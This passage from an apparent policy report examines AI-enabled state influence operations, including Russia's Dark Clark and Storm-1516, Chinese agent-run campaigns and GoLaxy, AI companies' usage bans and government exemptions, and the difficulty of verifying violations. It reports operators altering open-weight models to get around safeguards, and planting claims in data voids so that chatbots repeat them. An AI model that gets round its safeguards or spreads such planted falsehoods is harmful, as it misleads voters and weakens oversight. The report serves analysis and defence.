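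Russia also wants a binding treaty. Its 2011 draft convention listed psychological campaigns meant to destabilise another country's society among the main threats, and would have let each state govern its own "information space" under national law. Russia offered an updated outline in 2023, backed by a few allies, including Belarus and North Korea. Neither has come close to adoption.

A Russian resolution did better in December 2018, when the General Assembly adopted it by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. The United States and its allies voted against it. The resolution repeated a duty from the Assembly's 1981 declaration to abstain from hostile propaganda meant to interfere in another state's affairs. American prosecutors had charged the Internet Research Agency ten months earlier, so Russia won its majority even after a large Russian operation had been exposed. That counts against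 the first prediction, though many governments were probably voting for the working group that the resolution created, which gave every UN member a seat.

### China's clause on AI

President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023. In it, the Chinese government opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation, intervening in other countries' internal affairs" and for endangering other states' sovereignty.

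The clause lists manipulation separately from disinformation, so it could apply to fake citizens who post accurate stories, which the Human Rights Council's call to refrain may not cover. It is also more specific about AI than anything Russia has proposed. But China says only that it opposes these uses. The initiative does not commit Chinese services to refrain from them and includes no way to check whether they do.

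### When foreign criticism counts as interference

Official domestic documents show how broadly the two governments understand the threat. The information security doctrine that Putin approved in December 2016 warns of growing foreign pressure on the Russian population, especially the young, intended to erode traditional values. In China, a 2013 Communist Party circular known as Document No. 9 listed Western ideas of constitutional democracy and press freedom among the dangers facing the party. Chinese officials routinely call foreign reporting on the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang lies.

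Moscow or Beijing can therefore count an accurate newspaper story as interference, while under the Western texts the offence would be banning the story. The two sets of texts lead to different conclusions in most of these cases.

| Case | Western-sponsored texts | Russian and Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers pose as Filipinos and claim that Chinese vaccines are fake | A breach, as disinformation | A breach, as interference |
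| Invented citizens post accurate news about a foreign election | Unclear, since most texts cover only disinformation | A breach, if it manipulates opinion or undermines stability |
| A foreign broadcaster openly airs accurate reports on official corruption | Protected speech | A threat, if officials think it undermines stability |
| A government blocks that broadcaster's website | A restriction on free expression | Lawful control of its own information space |

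### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, names a Russian operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person who supposedly led the Social Research Center. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) reports that the operators used the Clark identity to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI thinks the researchers worked in good faith and did not know that their employers were in Russia.

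The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. In its most successful effort, operators posing as education officials in Lima emailed schools and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one school did so, and a Peruvian outlet reported the event. A Polish outlet then picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

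The operators also fabricated leaked documents and recordings. In one fake audio clip, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians. In another, which appeared in May during anti-government protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

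OpenAI rated Dark Clark 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign reaches into public debate. Most operations it tracks score 1 or 2, and it had never before reported disrupting one that scored 5. The rating reflects the Polish politician's response, so it measures reach, not whether anybody changed their mind or how much AI contributed. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors and less often to generate fakes. OpenAI found that in some of the reports, the operators exaggerated their successes or took credit for events they had not caused.

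In the same report, OpenAI gave an Iranian operation a rating of 4. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the social media comments the operators generated drew little attention, although one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial firm's campaign for hire, but could not identify the firm.

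### How far the evidence reaches into the Russian state

There is good evidence that Dark Clark's operators worked from Russia. They wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian and used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not serve Russia. The evidence about their employer is weaker. They asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for work that investigators had already linked to Politology, including a false story that President Javier Milei of Argentina had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But OpenAI could not establish that Dark Clark and Politology were the same organisation, and the operators, who had falsely claimed credit for other events, may have done so here too.

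Separate evidence links Politology to the Russian state. Forbidden Stories, a journalists' consortium, and its partners obtained 1,431 pages of the network's internal documents from 2023 and 2024. Forbidden Stories reports that officers of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, met the network's head on 15 December 2023, four months after Prigozhin's death, to set up a secret funding channel. All Eyes on Wagner (2026), a research project that worked on the same leak, puts the network's budget at about $750,000 a month from January to October 2024. The network spent roughly $280,000 to plant about 250 articles in more than 20 Argentine outlets, according to The Rio Times' *Leaked Documents Expose Russia’s Propaganda Network Across Latin America*.

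Anyone who wanted to hold Moscow responsible for Dark Clark would need to prove all of these links, and the middle one is missing. The Comintern posed the same problem. The Social Research Center was not the only Russian front of its kind. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) and Lautman report that the institute credited articles to researchers who had not written them.

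### The Talarico video

Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the invented stories about Zelenskyy's yacht, relies more heavily on fabrication. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account.

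The next morning NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim, and AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it, according to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center. Brandt blames a data void, a period when a new claim is circulating and no reliable source has yet addressed it. She doubts that the operators were deliberately targeting chatbots.

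Chatbots do much better with older stories. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all of them corrected the premise. By then fact-checkers had addressed the story, whereas the Talarico video was less than a day old. The results of a larger British test fell between these extremes. Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026) reports that chatbots cited falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries.

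Graphika and other independent researchers linked the Talarico video to Storm-1516. They had a long record of the group's work to draw on, including a similar false accusation against Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota in 2024, which US intelligence officials publicly blamed on Russia at the time. The Trump administration has since dismantled the centre that Brandt ran. European governments have gone further in tying the campaign to the Russian state. In May 2025 French investigators described funding from a suspected officer of Russian military intelligence, and in December Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over Storm-1516's interference in its federal election. The Russian embassy called the accusation absurd.

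France and Germany had become the campaign's main targets as they took over more of the military aid to Ukraine. According to *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026), NewsGuard counted 34 false claims about the two countries since January 2025 that together drew 274 million views. View counts can include bots and repeat visits, so the audience was probably much smaller.

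### Agents built on Chinese models

The firmest attribution of a Chinese campaign to a state body predates these tools. In April 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with using fake accounts to harass dissidents and spread propaganda. China's foreign ministry called the case political manipulation.

In its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, OpenAI linked a case called China's "Cyber Special Operations" to a user in Chinese law enforcement. In June it banned two groups of accounts that it described only as likely originating in China, according to its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Their operators posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across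 several platforms, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

The operators of the agent-run campaigns that The New York Times reported in September 2026 used Chinese open-weight models, so they did not need an American AI company. Anyone can download and run these models, and their makers cannot monitor how they are used. The operators altered the models to get around safeguards and ran agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. US officials described it as one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, according to *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation.

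American intelligence agencies and private experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. This attribution is weaker than the one in the 2023 indictment, because "state-backed" can mean anything from a direct order to a grant and the officials have not published their evidence. One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, confirmed some facts. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that it had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but that only about 1,000 worked. He called the project defensive research. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election, which could fit either a test or a campaign to inflame argument.

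### The GoLaxy papers

In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described almost 400 pages of internal papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the papers, GoLaxy offered customers software that collected social media posts, profiled individuals and used AI, including a DeepSeek model, to write tailored messages for realistic fake personas to post. The company had tried to influence public opinion in Hong Kong around the 2020 national security law and in Taiwan before its 2024 election. It had also gathered data on at least 117 members of the US Congress.

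GoLaxy denied running networks of fake accounts or building psychological profiles, and said it relied on public data. The papers are good evidence of the company's ties to Chinese state customers and of what it could do or hoped to sell. But some of the claims may be salesmanship, and nobody has shown that GoLaxy sent messages to Americans. Its product closely resembles what US Special Operations Command asked contractors for in 2025, including the profiling of critics. A request to contractors is weak evidence of American operations, and a supplier's sales material is only somewhat stronger evidence of Chinese ones.

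### Denial and boasting

Both governments usually deny these operations or ignore questions about them. When Drozdiak asked about AI-aided campaigns before the 2026 American midterms, the Russian embassy in Washington did not reply. A Chinese embassy spokesperson said China was "opposed to the dissemination of disinformation for political purposes" and to the use of cybersecurity issues to smear it, wording close to that of Xi's initiative.

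China often adds a countercharge. In September 2023 the US State Department published a report on Chinese information manipulation, and China's foreign ministry responded by calling the United States an "empire of lies". Xi launched his AI initiative less than three weeks later. Chinese officials have never publicly defended a right to run fake accounts abroad, although the People's Liberation Army has openly listed "public opinion warfare" among its tasks since 2003.

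Some Russians have been much less guarded. Putin suggested in 2017 that patriotic hackers might be fighting on their own initiative against people who spoke ill of Russia, but denied that the state was involved. Prigozhin said in November 2022 that Russians had interfered in American elections and would continue to. Three months later he said he had founded the Internet Research Agency to protect Russia from Western propaganda. Margarita Simonyan, editor-in-chief of the state broadcaster RT, boasted on Russian television that it had built "an entire empire of covert projects" to influence Western audiences, according to the American indictment of two RT employees in September 2024.

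Simonyan's remark comes closest to disputing the norm's validity, because she runs a state broadcaster and plainly expected approval. But Russian diplomats have not repeated it, and Russia still sponsors texts against interference. Prigozhin claimed reprisal as his defence. Moscow's definition is so broad that openly broadcast foreign news counts as the first attack, so this claim needs very little provocation.

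### Scoring Russia and China

Russia and China both say they accept the norm against influence operations. They have supported every consensus report in the UN security talks since 2021, and each has proposed stronger wording. China nevertheless dissociated itself from the Human Rights Council's 2022 call for states to refrain from such operations.

Governments' reactions to influence operations depend on their alliances. The United States and European governments have imposed sanctions, expelled diplomats and brought charges against Russians. Bolivia rebutted a fake recording, which corrected the story but did not penalise its source. Russia and China constantly accuse Western governments but have not publicly accused each other, even though researchers and US officials keep finding operators in both countries.

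Both states comply poorly, though the evidence is clearer for Russia. Several investigations support the case against Storm-1516, and leaked papers tie Politology to the SVR, whereas much of the recent evidence on China supports only a finding of "likely originating" there. Agent-run campaigns have spread across three countries, which might support the fourth prediction, that unpunished breaches lead others to copy them. But capable free models became available to everyone at about the same time, which would explain the spread without imitation.

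Russia and China have implemented extensive information controls at home. Russia has criminalised "false information" about its army since March 2022, and China has banned the use of synthetic media to spread fake news since January 2023. Neither is known to have an equivalent rule for its own services' work in other countries.

### One norm or two

The sponsors of norms against influence operations disagree about what the norms should mainly prohibit. For Western governments, the typical offender is a state that hides behind invented people. For Moscow and Beijing, it is a foreign power that turns a population against its government, and whether it does so openly matters much less. The sponsors of the weapons regimes agreed on the central case. American and Soviet officials both knew that an anthrax warhead was banned, and they argued about marginal cases such as a test bomblet or tear gas.

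Russia and Western governments therefore hold different norms that overlap. The UN experts could agree in 2021 on their sentence about covert information campaigns partly because a Russian official could take it to mean Western support for protest movements, while an American could take it to mean the Internet Research Agency, so the two sides agree on less than the shared wording suggests. Outside the overlap, Western governments reject the Russian norm as censorship, and Russia rejects the idea that foreign criticism is protected speech.

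Where the definitions overlap, however, Russia cannot blame the Western one for its difficulties. Under the terms of Russia's own 2015 code, releasing a fake recording during protests in La Paz interferes in Bolivia's internal affairs and undermines its stability. China's initiative opposes AI-run networks that post false political claims under invented names. If the attributions are right, both governments are breaking rules they wrote.

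Accusations within the overlap still lose force because a Russian official can always answer with an example from outside it, as the Soviet ambassador Alexander Troyanovsky did in 1935. A government in Latin America or Africa that hears both complaints has no agreed definition for telling them apart, and may reasonably decide that neither accuser deserves its support.

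## AI companies: bans on influence operations and government customers

Governments disagree about whether the main offence is a hidden sender or a hostile message. The leading American AI companies' rules mostly target hidden senders, and the companies can enforce them by closing accounts. But they also sell their models to governments, and the US military has asked contractors for AI agents that could run influence operations.

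### What the companies forbid

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed ban. Its *Usage Policy* forbids users to invent people, accounts or media outlets to mislead readers about where a message comes from. Users may not "intentionally conceal the sponsorship of content or messaging intended to influence public opinion", or spread content through sites that only appear independent. The ban applies even when the content is true, so it covers invented citizens who post accurate news. It also covers building or selling tools for such campaigns, and planting misleading sources for chatbots to find. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company terms. A separate guide, *Using agents according to our Usage Policy*, bars people from automating influence operations with AI agents.

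OpenAI's wording is shorter. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and election interference, but do not mention influence operations by name. The company's rules were more explicit two years earlier, when *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) summarised them as forbidding content falsely attributed to nonexistent authors or organisations. The general ban on deceit should still cover that, and OpenAI continues to close the accounts of covert campaigns. But the shorter wording leaves the company more room to decide whether, for example, a news site with accurate stories and an obscure sponsor is deceitful. Its rule on elections would not settle such a case. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines "political campaigning" as mass-produced messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so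 a campaign against a Chinese vaccine would fall outside it.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, forbids impersonation meant to deceive, misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing off generated content as purely human work. Google says it may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

### Exemptions for governments

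Anthropic's policy allows the company to adapt its restrictions in contracts with "certain governmental customers" to fit the customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The policy does not list any restriction that such a contract must keep.

Anthropic's earlier help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in December 2025, gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company might allow. Anthropic promised that all other restrictions would remain, including the ban on "disinformation campaigns". The page covered only models at the second level of Anthropic's risk scale, which left out its most capable ones.

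OpenAI prohibits the use of its models for national security or intelligence work without its review and approval. In principles published in July 2026, it lists three things it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgment, and uses that evade legal obligations or oversight. The list does not include covert influence abroad, and the principles "do not categorically exclude" intelligence or offensive military operations.

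A hidden campaign abroad might still count as evading the law, but that would be hard to argue, since Congress has authorised such campaigns and the rule of non-intervention does not cover most propaganda. A soldier who posed as a Filipino under a valid order would probably not be evading the law. OpenAI expects its decisions on particular cases to build up into a kind of "case law". It has promised to share these precedents inside the company but not to publish them.

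### The demand for all lawful uses

In the autumn of 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order therefore extended the demand to OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. These details come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit that followed.

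Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He also threatened to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

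Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

### Why influence operations were not a red line

The two uses that Anthropic refused did not include covert influence abroad, which Amodei (2026) does not mention in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He supported "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" and wrote that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

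Sceptics infer that a company with only two red lines is willing to give up everything else, including its ban on disinformation campaigns. Anthropic's defenders argue that a willingness to compromise on some uses does not extend to this one, and they point to the December help page, which kept the ban even for government customers. The sceptics reply that the page gave an example of one possible arrangement and did not commit Anthropic to keeping the ban in every contract.

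The court's findings support the sceptics' view but do not prove it. By January 2026 the Pentagon's suppliers worked under a special Anthropic policy that permitted offensive cyber operations, although the help page had said that the ban on "malicious cyber operations" would stay. Anthropic could answer that a lawful military operation is not malicious. But the public page did not show what the military was allowed to do, and the same may be true of the public rules on disinformation. The ruling does not list influence operations among the permitted activities, and nobody has shown that the military used Claude for one.

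Anthropic's stated reasons for its two red lines would also not have led it to add a third against influence operations. Amodei argued that mass surveillance threatens Americans' liberties and that today's models are too unreliable to control weapons. Fake accounts abroad do not target Americans, and models already write convincing posts. In an essay that January, Amodei had called both mass propaganda and domestic mass surveillance illegitimate, but he was discussing abuses within democracies.

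### Courts and contracts since March

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, the district court blocked the measures on 26 March, and the government appealed a week later, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 27 August the same court issued its final ruling, mostly in Anthropic's favour, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a proper hearing and exceeded its powers under the statute.

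The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took the opposite view of the second designation and refused to suspend it in April. The court cited the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts. The court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

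The vote was 2–1, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), the legal commentator Samuel Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

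Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the military could still avoid its restrictions. The California judge accepted that the Pentagon is "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Although a company may refuse without being punished for its opinions, the military may therefore buy the same service from a more willing competitor.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal. After criticism, it added wording on 2 March that rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The Intercept objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so outsiders could not check its claims.

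The published wording would do little to protect foreign audiences. The units that ran the vaccine campaign belong to military commands, so excluding intelligence agencies would not stop them from using OpenAI's models. The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly defended concern Americans, the use of force or compliance with the law, and none explicitly protects foreigners from covert propaganda.

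### Whose operations the companies have reported

No AI developer is known to have reported an influence operation by the US government. OpenAI's 2024 report named two networks from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and STOIC, a company in Israel that generated posts about the war in Gaza. OpenAI attributed the operation to STOIC and did not name a client. Days later, *The New York Times* reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for a STOIC campaign aimed at American lawmakers. The ministry denied it.

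Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. Turkey and France are both American allies. In France, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to an advertising agency called LKM Company, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Its targets included the United States. Anthropic found no evidence that a government had directed it.

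Companies do, then, expose operators in allied countries, at least when a private firm is running the campaign. The absence of American cases may mean that there were no operations to find, that the companies are reluctant to embarrass an important customer, or that they cannot see what that customer does. The court ruling supports the last explanation for Claude. Anthropic has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses its models. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the system cannot block anything. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts.

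Meta was better placed than AI companies are to detect US operations when it reported the network linked to the US military in 2022, because those accounts had to appear on its own platforms. An AI company might notice a Pentagon contractor using an ordinary commercial account, but it would be much less likely to notice the same contractor on a classified network. The lack of company reports about American operations is therefore equally weak evidence that the companies favour the US government and that the government has shown restraint.

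The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have interests of their own. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed a network of Chinese origin that campaigned covertly against new data centres in the United States. OpenAI depends on such data centres, so although the finding may well be right, critics of the company have reason to want outside confirmation.

### The limit set by open-weight models

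A company can cut off only people who depend on its service. The operators of the agent-run campaigns in China and Iran used open-weight models, so they did not depend on one. The licence of such a model may forbid deception, but its developer cannot stop violators by closing their accounts.

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that operators may also use different models at different stages of their work, and that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had tried to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister with ChatGPT. When one company refuses, such a user can try another model. Open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, but this matters little for writing short political comments. It may matter more for agents that must run accounts for weeks without supervision, so company bans could still make the most ambitious campaigns harder.

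The United States has even less need to evade the bans, because it can negotiate an exemption or choose another supplier. The two suppliers that want its business most could serve it without changing their public rules.

### Whether the companies' rule can outlast Washington's defection

No major American AI developer claims that covert influence operations are acceptable, but the companies' commitment is much less clear when the customer is a government. Anthropic's current policy omits the assurance about disinformation that the company gave in 2025, and OpenAI's principles never contained one.

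OpenAI and Anthropic have reacted quickly to breaches when the user is Russian, Chinese or a private firm. They close the accounts, share evidence with others in the industry and publish reports. In the Pentagon dispute, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. That showed some solidarity over a company's right to set limits, though OpenAI itself signed with the Pentagon. None of the limits in dispute concerned propaganda.

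Outsiders do not know whether government customers comply with the bans, because they have seen neither the full contracts nor the records of use. The companies implement the bans strongly on their own services, where investigators and automated systems look for abuse. For the Pentagon, Anthropic's restrictions were only a contract term that the company had no technical means to enforce.

The companies' bans will probably survive against foreign influence operations, but they are unlikely to restrain the United States. Washington's conduct gives the companies no reason to let Russian or Iranian operators back in, and doing so would risk their commercial reputation. But the Pentagon punished a supplier for defending two restrictions that the Pentagon said it had no wish to breach. A company considering a third restriction, to protect foreign audiences, would have to expect the same treatment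 and would have fewer allies at home.

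## Whether violations can be detected and proved

Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models, and foreign governments can see even less. A state that gave up its fake accounts would want a way to check that its rivals had done the same, which arms control negotiators call verification. For influence operations, investigators must find the hidden network and then show who is behind it.

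### Why honest states refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though limits would save both sides money, because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Iraq obstructed inspectors before 2003 even though it had nothing to hide, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weak, while Britain resisted them for fear of revealing its own weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could monitor without inspections.

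In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that has promised not to arm weighs the gain from cheating against the risk of losing the benefits of the deal. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme produces a weapon in a given period, and τ the chance that the other side notices a programme that has not yet produced one. A finished weapon is always discovered, so the chance of discovery is λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 10% and τ is 20%, this is 28%.

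A successful influence operation does not reveal itself, so the chance of discovering it depends only on τ and falls to 20%. The benefits of keeping the promise would have to be 40% larger to discourage cheating equally well.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that how hard a technology is to police depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armies and businesses use it. Nuclear plants for power and for bombs look alike, but they are few and isolated, so inspectors can enter them without learning much about the rest of a country's defences. Military and civilian satellites have been both hard to tell apart and widely used since the 1970s. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to fail for the same reasons.

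### A violation that looks like marketing

Influence operations, like military satellites, are hard to tell apart from civilian activity. An inspector would find an office with laptops, a language model, some social media accounts and an advertising budget. Ordinary businesses, such as shoe companies, have all of these, and they also test messages on small audiences and hire influencers. There is no stockpile to count, and an operator can delete the accounts before the inspector arrives.

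An inspection thorough enough to show whether a government was running covert propaganda would expose other secrets. The US command for secret missions wanted fake online identities for gathering information from forums, and other intelligence services presumably use them too. An inspector who checked whether those identities also posted propaganda would learn which ones belonged to spies, so even a government that had stopped its propaganda would refuse the inspection.

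Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing this problem regulate behaviour, which others can observe, rather than the technology. The drawback is that others can respond only after the damage is done. That is easier to accept for a false story than for a nerve agent, but voters have no time to hear a correction if the story is released the day before an election.

### What platforms can see

Most investigations of behaviour start with a social media company, which can see whether accounts share a device, a payment card or a login pattern. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the company acts on deception and coordination, regardless of what the accounts post or whether their operators are foreign or domestic. A well-written AI post therefore does not protect an account. Meta has traced networks to 81 countries, and the latest cases came from France, Spain, Israel and Ukraine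 as well as Russia and Iran.

AI agents make coordinated accounts harder to detect. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that detectors generally look for accounts too similar to be independent. Agents can give each account its own slang and posting schedule. In August 2026 Meta had not yet seen criminals or propagandists use agents extensively, but it doubted that defenders would keep their advantage indefinitely. The next month, reporters revealed agent-run campaigns on Facebook and Instagram.

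Contractors hide who is behind an influence operation. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell or use once they were old enough to look established. Meta treated them as a fraud case, but a propagandist who bought such accounts would also get a login history pointing to Pakistan. The Israeli firm IntelEye bought its accounts ready-made.

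Outsiders have lost much of their ability to check the platforms' findings. Twitter, now X, ended academics' free access to its data in 2023. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how posts spread. Meta says in a filing under the EU's disinformation code that it keeps an archive of data from the networks it has removed for qualified researchers. Since October 2025 EU rules have also let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, which may reverse some of the loss. Meta now publishes its findings twice a year, down from almost monthly in 2020 and 2021.

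### What AI companies can see

An AI company can learn from its logs what operators were trying to do. The reports that Dark Clark's operators wrote with ChatGPT contained details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to NPR, although OpenAI could not identify the superior who received the reports. Since the operators seldom used ChatGPT to write the propaganda, a search for AI-written posts would have missed most of the operation.

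Operators who use open-weight models leave AI companies no logs. OpenAI and Anthropic still publish cases in 2026, but they can report only on their own users. Their evidence about who sponsored an operation is also limited, because a contractor's prompts need not mention the client. OpenAI's phrase "likely originating from China", for example, leaves open whether a ministry, a company or a few nationalists were responsible.

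### What outside researchers can add

Independent researchers can connect a new operation to earlier ones, as Graphika did with the Talarico video. They can also report on a platform or an AI company that is reluctant to report on itself. They need data for both tasks, and many also need grants.

The US State Department's Global Engagement Center spent a significant share of its budget on outside organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department’s Global Engagement Center*. That funding ended when the centre closed. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had studied the accounts with Pentagon links, lost most of its staff in 2024. Graphika, NewsGuard and the Clemson researchers were still publishing in 2026, as were the EU's diplomatic service and the French agency that tracks foreign interference.

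Colley (2026), in *Counter-FIMI*, a review for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, finds that most research on influence operations concerns Russian operations in rich Western countries. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which uses Mali and Ethiopia as its cases, argues that the shortage of training data in African languages may limit defences there. A campaign in Amharic may therefore go unnoticed for longer than one in English, and the set of known operations partly reflects where researchers have looked.

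Some newer methods leave no fake accounts to find. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two chatbots, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on claims that appeared on pro-Kremlin websites but hardly anywhere else. About 70% of each model's answers repeated the claim. Among those answers, Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% and Claude in 28%.

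Such evidence is hard to collect reliably. Researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village, and its answers ranged from a denial to an unqualified yes. Claude sometimes searched the web without listing its sources, so counting its links would have missed some of the Russian material it used. The Index also has critics. Its ratings of American news sites helped provoke the lawsuit over State Department funding.

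### From a network to a government

The evidence discussed so far may show that accounts are fake, that the same people run them and that those people work in a certain country. It rarely shows who gave the order. An intelligence service can sometimes establish this by intercepting messages or recruiting an insider, but publishing the proof may expose the source, so governments often publish only their conclusion and ask others to trust it.

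The United States has fewer people monitoring foreign influence operations than it had two years ago. In September 2024, *Foreign Disinformation*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, described monitoring by the State Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security. Since then the State Department's unit has closed. The office that oversees American intelligence cut more than 500 jobs, about 30% of its staff, between January and August 2025. The office then scaled back its centre on foreign influence and divided its duties among other offices, according to the Brennan Center.

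Leaks have supplied some of the missing evidence, as they did with Politology and GoLaxy. But investigators cannot obtain leaks on demand, and the accused can call the documents forgeries.

A public accusation is a political decision as well as a finding. Colley notes that sanctions and criminal charges require attribution, and that an accusation looks more credible when several countries make it together. In countries friendly to Russia or China, an accusation against them may convince nobody. Attributions also change. In 2025 Meta revised its account of a long-running Iranian operation and linked it to a known network called Endless Mayfly (Meta, *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report*, 2025). A government would find such a correction much harder to make if it had already expelled diplomats over the original attribution.

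### Why most alarms could be false

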